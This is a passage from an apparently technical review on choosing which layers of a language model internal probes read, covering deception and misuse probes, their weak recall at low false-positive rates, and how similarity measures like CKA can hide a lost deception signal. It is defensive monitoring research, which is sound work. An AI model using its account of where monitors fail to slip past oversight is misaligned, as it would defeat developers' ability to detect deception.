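# Locating processing stages across a language model's layers to decide where to place internal monitors

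## Layers, probes and the choice of where to read

A large language model processes text through a sequence of similar blocks called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32. At each layer, the model computes thousands of numbers for each piece of text, and some of them carry information that never appears in the output. An internal monitor is a small classifier that reads these numbers as the model runs and raises an alert when they resemble those that accompany deception, a harmful request or something else the developer wants to detect.

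AI companies already use such monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes, the simplest kind, at the first tier of the company's internal monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that contributed to probes Google DeepMind has deployed against cyber attacks. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe screens every exchange for attempts to trick the model into bypassing its safeguards. Much of the appeal of probes is that they add almost no computation, because the model already produces the activations they read.

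Anyone who builds a monitor has to decide which layers it reads. Many researchers think the layers fall into a few stages, runs of consecutive layers that do one kind of processing. They look for the boundaries between stages by comparing layers with measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. A map of the stages might show where to place a monitor, but even if the boundaries exist, using them to choose layers may not improve the monitor.

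### What a layer adds and what a probe reads

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through the layers. In the standard design, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a small neural network called an MLP then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

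$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the attention block added and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP added. The running vector is called the residual stream, and it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Information added by layer 12 may therefore still be readable at layer 20, which matters a good deal for how useful stage boundaries are for placing monitors.

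"Activations" can mean any of the numbers a model computes internally for a given input, but here the term usually means the residual stream after a particular layer. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers. For example, layer 12 of 32 is at 37.5%.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built one to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B. They cut the last five words off each of 306 true facts and presented each truncated fact twice as the assistant's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe read only the reply, which was identical in both versions, so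 any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction.

The most common kind of probe is logistic regression. It multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy $-\sum_i \left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one. The model itself stays frozen. Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful classifier might learn to solve the task by itself. As *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains, its success could then reflect its own capacity more than anything in the activations.

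The difference-in-means probe needs no optimisation at all. Take the average activation $\mu^+$ over the positive examples and the average $\mu^-$ over the negative ones, and score new text along the line between them:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \theta^\top x$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for difference-in-means probes because logistic regression can miss the intended direction. If another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the overlap. In their experiments the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but the difference-in-means direction had more causal influence on the model's output. For detection alone, which probe works better varies. On test data unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio got their best results for deception and high-stakes requests with logistic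 regression, and for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) with difference in means.

### Ranking well and alarming well

Researchers usually grade a probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

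An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. A working monitor, however, needs a threshold to determine when it raises the alarm.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures the share of harmful cases a monitor flags when it may flag at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of harmless ones. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the monitor's scores on harmful and harmless cases, the threshold $t$ must satisfy $\Pr(S^- > t) \le \alpha$, and recall is $\Pr(S^+ > t)$.

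The share of traffic that a deployed monitor can acceptably flag is small because nearly all of that traffic is harmless. If a hundred of a million conversations are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, so 99 in 100 alarms are wrong even if the monitor catches every harmful case. Test sets hide this problem because misuse is much more common in benchmarks designed to study it than in real use, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. For comparison, the complete system of Cunningham and colleagues, in which classifiers that use more compute recheck what the probe flags, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

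A probe with a high AUROC can still have poor recall. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in the reports that AI agents write after a task. Its AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These false-positive rates are per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false positive in about 15% of runs.

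Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a still wider gap between AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold. A probe meant to detect when agents obey instructions planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.922, but it detected none of 38 positive cases at the threshold intended to give 5% false alarms. Gao had required 40 positives in advance, so this result is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of the detection rate. In an exploratory comparison, Gao also found that overall AUROC fell while performance at the 10% alarm setting improved, so the layer with the best AUROC may not be the best one at the threshold a monitor will use.

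### The placement problem

For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produces 32,000 residual-stream vectors, one for each token at each layer. The placement problem is choosing which of these vectors a probe should read and how to combine them.

Token position and layer interact, so they can't always be chosen separately. A probe may read only the last token, average over all tokens or learn how to weight them. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mostly in the final word, so last-token probes performed best and averaging diluted the signal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes that distinguish test-like prompts from real use. In five models, the last-token probe worked best between the middle and final layers, but in a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers and was close to chance everywhere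 else.

Researchers usually choose a layer by running a layer sweep. They run labelled examples through the model, store the activations from every layer, train one probe per layer and keep the layer whose probe scores best on held-out examples. Bajwa and Poesio did this over all 32 layers of their model, taking the earliest layer when several tied, and selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes requests. *TRACE* (2026) uses nearly the same method for harmful responses, with accuracy instead of AUROC, and selects layers 20, 14 and 34 in three different models.

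On the data used for the sweep, a fairly wide band of layers often does about equally well, so these best layers are less definite than they look. The deception probe scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), detection peaked at layer 23 in two sizes of the Qwen3 model, but the confidence interval at the peak overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. When *TRACE* repeated two of its sweeps with longer inputs and more random seeds, each chosen layer stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the best.

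Generalizing to new kinds of data is harder. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes were almost perfect on held-out examples similar to their training data, but the best of them reached only 0.706 on role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Layers 11 to 20 are practically tied on the training data, so a sweep on that data can't show which of them would have worked best on the role-played scenarios.

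### What a map of stages could offer

The idea of processing stages began with linguistics. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed the layers of BERT, Google's text-encoding model, and found the traditional steps of language analysis in their textbook order, from parts of speech through parsing to working out which phrases refer to the same thing. It also found that the model revised early decisions in light of later ones. A follow-up, *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual model, though the order was less clear on closer inspection. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), by a team led by Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, extended the idea to modern language models and proposed four universal stages of inference, but cautioned that the boundaries are fuzzy and that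 several stages can run at once. Emily Cheng and colleagues described a phase in the middle layers where the activations temporarily spread over more dimensions. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) reviews both lines of work.

Such a map requires only ordinary text, with no labels for deception or harm. Its most obvious use is to narrow the search for layers to probe. This saves little when a probe reads one layer, because training 32 small probes on stored activations takes little compute. It saves more when a probe reads several layers at once, as Cunningham and colleagues allow by concatenating the layers' activations. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and an 80-layer model has 3,160, before counting the choices of token position. Elaborate probes also take more compute to train. Kramár and colleagues trained each of theirs from 100 random starting points, and training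 on very long inputs took 22 times as much compute. Their probes read a single fixed layer from the middle of the model.

A map of stages might also help developers choose a layer in a new model. Bajwa and Poesio's comparisons suggest that relative depth is a poor guide. Their deception layer is at 37.5% depth, compared with 27.5% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) probed. Their layer for high-stakes requests is at 62.5%, compared with 38.75% for McKenzie and colleagues (2025), who used the same training data on a 70-billion-parameter model. The teams selected their layers in different ways, so model size may not explain all of the difference. If "just after the second boundary" held across models where "a third of the way up" does not, developers could use it to place monitors. Another option is to align activations between models. Lee and Kondor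 aligned the parts of the activations that affect the probes' outputs, which let them move safety monitors from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labels from the Mistral model.

The strongest argument for a label-free map is that real examples of deception are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples and many negative ones. They had too few positives to spare any for validation in their main experiments, so they fixed one layer per model in advance. They list a layer sweep as future work, since nobody knows the best layer beforehand. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack even a trustworthy test set for strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve some goal.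 A model that lies because a prompt gave it a deceptive character may just be following instructions. A layer sweep on such examples finds the best layer for detecting role-play, which may not be the best layer for detecting strategic deception. A map made without labels would avoid this bias, but the shortage of examples also makes it hard to check whether the map points to good layers.

All of this depends on the boundaries being real. They must stand out from the gradual change expected in any deep stack and stay in place when the text or the measure changes. Statistical tests can check this without training a probe, but even real boundaries may not show where to place a monitor. If Llama-3.1-8B were proven to have a boundary at layer 15, that would not help place the deception probe, which works almost perfectly on both sides of that layer, as one would expect if the residual stream simply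 carries the signal forward. Probes for the three behaviours also work best at three different layers of the same model. A map would therefore need a rule for matching behaviours to stages, and the obvious way to get that rule is to train probes on labelled data, which the map was meant to avoid.

Finding no distinct stages wouldn't settle where to place a monitor either. Even if activations changed smoothly from bottom to top, "read somewhere in the middle" might still be decent advice. Only a direct comparison can decide whether stages help. It would use three probes, one placed by the stage map, one by an ordinary layer sweep and one at a fixed middle layer, and measure all three at the same false-positive rate on data unlike the training set. The map is worth using only if it beats the fixed middle layer and either beats the sweep or matches it with fewer labels.

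## How similarity between layers is measured, and what distorts it

To map stages, a researcher runs the same inputs through a model, records the activations at two layers and computes a single score for their similarity. Repeating this for other pairs of layers reveals groups of similar consecutive layers, which look like stages. The score depends on the choice of measure, inputs and tokens. A poor choice can create a boundary where a probe would detect no change, or hide the loss of a signal that a monitor needs.

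### Centered kernel alignment

Put the activations from one layer in a matrix $X$, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each dimension, and those from another layer in $Y$. Subtract each column's mean, so that every column averages zero. Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, is then

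$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator therefore sums the squared dot products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Comparing $XX^\top$ with $YY^\top$ gives the same number. These two $n \times n$ matrices contain the similarity between each pair of inputs, with one matrix for each layer. CKA is high when inputs that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other.

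CKA stays the same if the activations are rotated or all multiplied by a constant, but it changes if some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they had proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives all full-rank sets of activations the same score when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions per layer, so such a measure would be useless on 1,000 prompts.

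The price is that CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal components of $X$ and $Y$, as unit vectors over the inputs, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variance each accounts for. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

A component with a hundredth of the variance of the largest one has almost no influence on the score.

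CKA became popular largely because of one test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and for each layer looked for the most similar layer in another network. CKA correctly picked the layer in the same position 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best measure based on canonical correlation. The test is weaker evidence for preferring CKA on language models, because when they repeated it on transformers, every measure did reasonably well and one version of canonical correlation slightly outperformed linear CKA.

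Researchers present similarity scores as a matrix or a profile. A similarity matrix holds the score for every pair of layers, and a run of similar layers appears in it as a bright square on the diagonal. A similarity profile keeps only the scores between neighbouring layers, which leaves 31 numbers for a 32-layer model. A profile can stay above 0.98 throughout while layers 1 and 32 have little in common, because small changes add up. A dip in a profile can also mark one odd layer rather than a boundary. For example, layer 14 may differ from both its neighbours while layers 13 and 15 resemble each other, which the matrix would show but the profile would not.

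### Other measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate best with each other, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One common score is the average of the squared correlations. Stretching a direction doesn't change this score, because the weights can undo the stretch. A variant called SVCCA first discards the principal components with the least variance, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, then applies CCA to the rest.

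The canonical correlations are also the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the columns of the two activation matrices. An angle of 0° means the layers share a pattern across inputs, and 90° means a pattern at one layer has no linear counterpart at the other. Because all layers of a model use the same residual stream, principal angles can instead compare the leading directions in activation space. This comparison shows whether two layers use the same directions, but not whether those directions carry the same information.

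Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains:

$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X - YR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the analyst scales $X$ and $Y$ to norm 1, the term $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. It still favours high-variance directions, but less than CKA does.

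Cosine similarity is simpler. It measures the angle between an input's vectors at two layers and averages over inputs. Unlike CKA, it changes if a layer rotates the activations, so it only makes sense where layers share coordinates.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and looks only at who is near whom. For each of $m$ inputs, it takes the $k$ nearest other inputs at each layer, $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$, and counts how many the two sets share:

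$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right|$$

This measure uses ranks, so a few enormous activations distort it less. However, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that it is sensitive to sampling noise on small test sets and to the choice of $k$. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that enlarging the test set while keeping $k$ fixed makes the measure compare smaller distances, so scores can fall even though the models haven't changed. Keeping $k/m$ fixed, where $m$ is the test set size, mostly avoided this in their experiments.

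Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that these measures often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in random initialisation learn similar representations.

### A worked example

Suppose a model processes four inputs, and three properties of them take these values:

$$a=(1,1,-1,-1),\quad b=(1,-1,1,-1),\quad c=(1,-1,-1,1)$$

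Let the vector $a$ stand for the topic, $b$ for whether the reply is deceptive, and $c$ for something irrelevant, such as the reply's formatting. Each vector has mean zero and squared length 4, and is orthogonal to the other two.

First compare a layer with columns $[a, b]$ to one with columns $[3a, b]$. The second layer represents topic three times as strongly and has left deception alone. The matrix $X^\top Y$ has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

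$$\text{CKA} = \frac{12^2+4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+4^2}} = \frac{160}{204.9} \approx 0.78$$

A linear probe that uses only the second column detects deception perfectly at both layers, even though a score of 0.78 would look like a large change in a similarity profile.

Now compare $[10a, b]$ to $[10a, c]$. The second layer has replaced deception with formatting:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{400^2+4^2}} = \frac{160000}{160016} \approx 0.9999$$

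The layers look identical, but a linear probe can no longer read $b$, which is uncorrelated with both remaining columns. (A nonlinear classifier could recover it by multiplying $a$ by $c$, but only because the example has so few inputs.)

| Measure | $[a,b]$ and $[3a,b]$: deception equally readable | $[10a,b]$ and $[10a,c]$: deception gone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.99 |
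| Mean cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Principal angles between column spaces | 0° and 0° | 0° and 90° |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=2$ | 1 | 0.5 |

SVCCA misses the loss because topic accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so the method discards the deception direction before comparing anything. Nearest-neighbour overlap detects the loss at $k=2$, but at $k=1$ it gives the second pair a perfect score. CCA gets both cases right, but it weights all directions equally, so on real activations with thousands of dimensions it also gives full weight to noise.

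A drop in CKA between layers therefore doesn't show that a monitoring probe needs to move, nor does high CKA across a stretch of layers show that a probe would work equally well at any of them. Misreading high CKA is the more dangerous mistake, because a developer who treats those layers as interchangeable might pick one where the signal has gone. When Ding and colleagues removed low-variance principal components from the activations of real networks, CKA barely changed, even when the removal significantly reduced the accuracy of probes.

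CKA and probes do sometimes agree. Kornblith and colleagues built an image network so deep that, by CKA, more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed the CKA result. But those classifiers predicted the object in the image, which the network had learned to distinguish and which probably accounted for much of the variance in its later layers. There is less reason to expect deception to account for so much of the variance in a language model.

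### Dominant inputs and dimensions

CKA weights directions by variance, so a few extreme inputs can determine its value. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that large image networks contain long runs of nearly identical layers, which appear as bright blocks in the similarity matrix. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the blocks to a small group of images. In one trained copy of a 164-layer network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another copy they had white ones. In the layers inside the block, these images produced much larger activations than other images did, all pointing in similar directions, so the first principal component accounted for most of the variance. CKA then reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components and doesn't measure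 anything else about the layers.

When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest projections on that component, the block vanished in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. The networks did respond strongly to background colour, so the blocks weren't noise, but they reflected how the network handled a few images rather than a stage that all inputs passed through.

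Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far this can go. Split the inputs into two groups and move one of them a distance $c$ in some direction. If $S$ is the smaller group and $\rho$ its share of the inputs, CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

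where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy. When $S$ is a single input out of 10,000, the first factor is about 0.0001, so one outlier can make two otherwise identical layers look unrelated. In an image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved a whole class of images without letting it cross the lines that separated the classes. CKA fell to almost 0, although one linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both versions. Moving a single image also brought CKA down, but it had to travel much further.

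They then trained networks to produce similarity maps of their choosing. Making all of one network's layers look alike only lowered its accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and other networks produced maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot with a similarly small loss of accuracy. Networks that perform about equally well can therefore have very different maps. This isn't evidence that published maps are wrong, because ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular map.

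In language models, a single dimension can distort similarity scores, just as a single input can. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured cosine similarity between random pairs of words in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the late layers, one to five of the 768 dimensions accounted for most of the similarity. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one dimension contributed more than 99%. Removing one dimension from layer 11 of BERT changed the similarity scores so much that the new ones explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones.

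These "rogue" dimensions had much less influence on the models' predictions than on similarity when Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured how the predictions changed, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer. They also found that no small set of dimensions dominated similarity in the early layers, so the layer at which a rogue dimension appears could easily be mistaken for a boundary between stages.

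They correct for this by standardising the activations, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarity scores then matched human judgments of word similarity better, and the apparent decline in late layers disappeared. CKA already subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so dimensions with very high variance can still distort it. However, standardising gives more weight to dimensions that may hold only noise, and it makes the result depend on the choice of axes. For dominant inputs, the remedy is to recompute the map without those that have the largest norms or projections on the first component. Switching to another version of CKA isn't enough, since every version Nguyen and colleagues tried was sensitive to dominant images, though the linear one produced the strongest blocks.

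### Too few inputs

With few inputs and many dimensions, ordinary CKA is high even for random numbers. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices. When both have $p$ dimensions, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

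For $p=4{,}096$, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, two unrelated layers would score about 0.89 on 500 inputs, 0.29 on 10,000 and 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations occupy far fewer dimensions than a layer has, so the inflation is smaller and can vary with depth. Emily Cheng and colleagues found that activations spread over more dimensions in the middle layers, so ordinary CKA on a small sample could be most inflated there. The map might then show a middle stage that is partly an artefact.

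The inflation comes from the diagonals of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, where each input meets itself. Debiased CKA removes them. Write $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, and replace each of the three terms in the CKA formula with the corresponding version of

$$\text{HSIC}_1 = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

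taking the square root of the two terms in the denominator. HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, the measure of dependence that CKA normalises, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The corrected score can range from −1 to 1. Researchers can also average it over small batches, which saves them from holding all the activations in memory.

Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA fell to about zero. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, adding noise to language-model activations or shuffling them raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

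"Debiased" doesn't mean unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance that does have one:

$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle \bar k,\bar k\rangle + \langle \bar h,\bar h\rangle - 2\langle \bar k,\bar h\rangle$$

Here $\bar k$ and $\bar h$ are the centred similarity functions that the two tables estimate. CKD has no normalising step, so it counts a change in the overall size of activations as a difference. An analyst comparing layers would have to decide whether to rescale the activations first. Xiong and colleagues argue only that CKD is easier to estimate, not that it is a better measure in general.

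*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) also corrects for the choice of neurons, which matters when researchers can record only some of them. It shows that debiased CKA can then be arbitrarily low even for perfectly aligned representations. Reading the whole residual stream avoids this problem, but keeping only a random subset of dimensions to save memory would bring it back.

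*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA scores between vision models stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that emphasises small distances needed 30,000. Language models may need different numbers of inputs, so it is safer to resample the inputs and check how much the scores change.

A permutation baseline shows what score to expect by chance. The analyst shuffles the rows of one layer's activations, so that each input at one layer meets a random input at the other, recomputes the similarity and repeats this many times. Shi and colleagues describe a calibration that uses a high quantile $c_\alpha$ of the resulting scores:

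$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{\max(s_{\text{obs}} - c_\alpha,\,0)}{s_{\max} - c_\alpha}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The order of operations matters. In work comparing vision and language models, researchers had taken the best score over all pairs of layers and calibrated that. Shi and colleagues found that the chance level of such a maximum grows with the effective dimension of the activations. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating it turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), whereas comparisons at fixed layers kept the sign of the trend. A search for the largest drop in a similarity profile also picks an extreme value, so its baseline has to repeat the whole search.

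A more basic limitation of permutation for stage maps is that it tests whether two layers are unrelated, and neighbouring layers of one model never are. They can therefore pass the test whether or not there is a boundary between them.

### Which tokens, and where in the layer

The choice of tokens affects a stage map as well as a probe, because it determines what counts as an input. Averaging over all tokens can ruin the comparison. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that averaging made almost any two words look identical in models that read from left to right, with cosine similarities of about 1.000 even for random pairs. The first token's activation was so large, whatever the text, that it dominated the average. Leaving that token out fixed the problem.

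Another option is to treat each token as a separate input. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues did this for Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes, in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). Each batch was a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and they averaged debiased scores over 1,000 batches. Their map shows how a model arranges tokens within a sequence. A monitor that gives one score per conversation depends on how the model arranges whole conversations, and that might change at different layers than the arrangement of tokens does. They note that they hadn't tried comparing whole sequences.

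Similarity also depends on where within a layer the activations are read. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in networks with residual connections. Activations taken after each block's output had joined the residual stream resembled one another, but activations from inside the blocks did not. No correction settles these choices in general. It makes sense to build the map from the same tokens and reading point that the monitor will use, and to check whether the boundaries stay in place when the pooling method changes.

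### Neighbours that are nearly the same by design

Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar by default. If an update is 30% as long as the vector it is added to and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still $1/\sqrt{1+0.3^2} \approx 0.96$. High similarity between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that they belong to the same stage.

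Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, measured similarity between layers mainly in vision transformers. Average cosine similarity followed CKA closely, which suggests that layers rotate the activations very little. Similarity also rose steadily as layers got closer together. Jiang and colleagues prove that this must happen if the network moves activations along a particular kind of shortest path, an assumption that real networks satisfy only approximately. In their model trained on the small CIFAR-10 image set, the late layers formed a block of similar layers, but in the same design trained on ImageNet, high similarity was limited to nearby layers and there were no obvious blocks.

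A transformer without stages would thus be expected to show a bright diagonal that fades with distance. A drop in similarity between two layers supports a boundary only if it is larger than their distance alone predicts, and checking this requires a null model of gradual change. Comparing each layer's updates instead of the residual stream removes the part that layers share. But probes usually read the stream, and a sharp change in the updates may barely affect it.

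A layer can also be doing something even when its activations are nearly identical to another layer's. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that high CKA shows that two layers preserve a similar geometry, not that one copies the other. In the worked example, a layer that scored 0.9999 had wiped out the signal.

### Untrained models that look more alike

A high CKA doesn't necessarily mean that two networks have learned similar things. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that two randomised image networks had a CKA of 0.99 at the first layer, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. They attribute the random networks' high score to similarities between the inputs, which persist after one layer whatever its weights.

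To correct for this, Cui and colleagues compute the similarity table $K_0$ of the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as they can from each layer's table $K$:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}$$

They then remove negative eigenvalues and apply CKA as usual. With this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. That demonstration used only 20 images and the ordinary CKA formula, so small-sample bias may account for some of the original 0.99. In a larger test on CIFAR-10 images, they checked how often similarity scores could be used to distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. Averaged over the network's blocks, the correction raised this rate from 24% to 50%, but the deeper blocks' scores did not distinguish the pairs with or without it.

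Other results on image networks are mixed. Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks, even though their features looked completely different. However, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image sets resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones.

Cárdenas Piepereit reports the most extreme reversal, between the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base:

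| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large dimensions in the trained models, which would also explain why the rank-based measure doesn't show it. Sample size may also have contributed, since the word list had only 24 pairs, or 48 inputs. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, unrelated random matrices of these models' widths would have an ordinary CKA of about 0.94 with that many inputs. The inflation would be much smaller for trained activations that vary mostly along one or two dimensions. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which have different designs, so it doesn't show that the layers within one model would behave the same way.

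An untrained copy of the same model is a useful control for a stage map. If its similarity matrix has the same blocks on the same text, training didn't create them. A block found only in the trained model is weaker evidence of a stage, because training also produces rogue dimensions and unusually large first-token activations, which can distort the matrix. Before treating such a block as a stage, an analyst should check that it remains after standardising the activations and dropping the first token.

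## Studies that draw stage boundaries from activations

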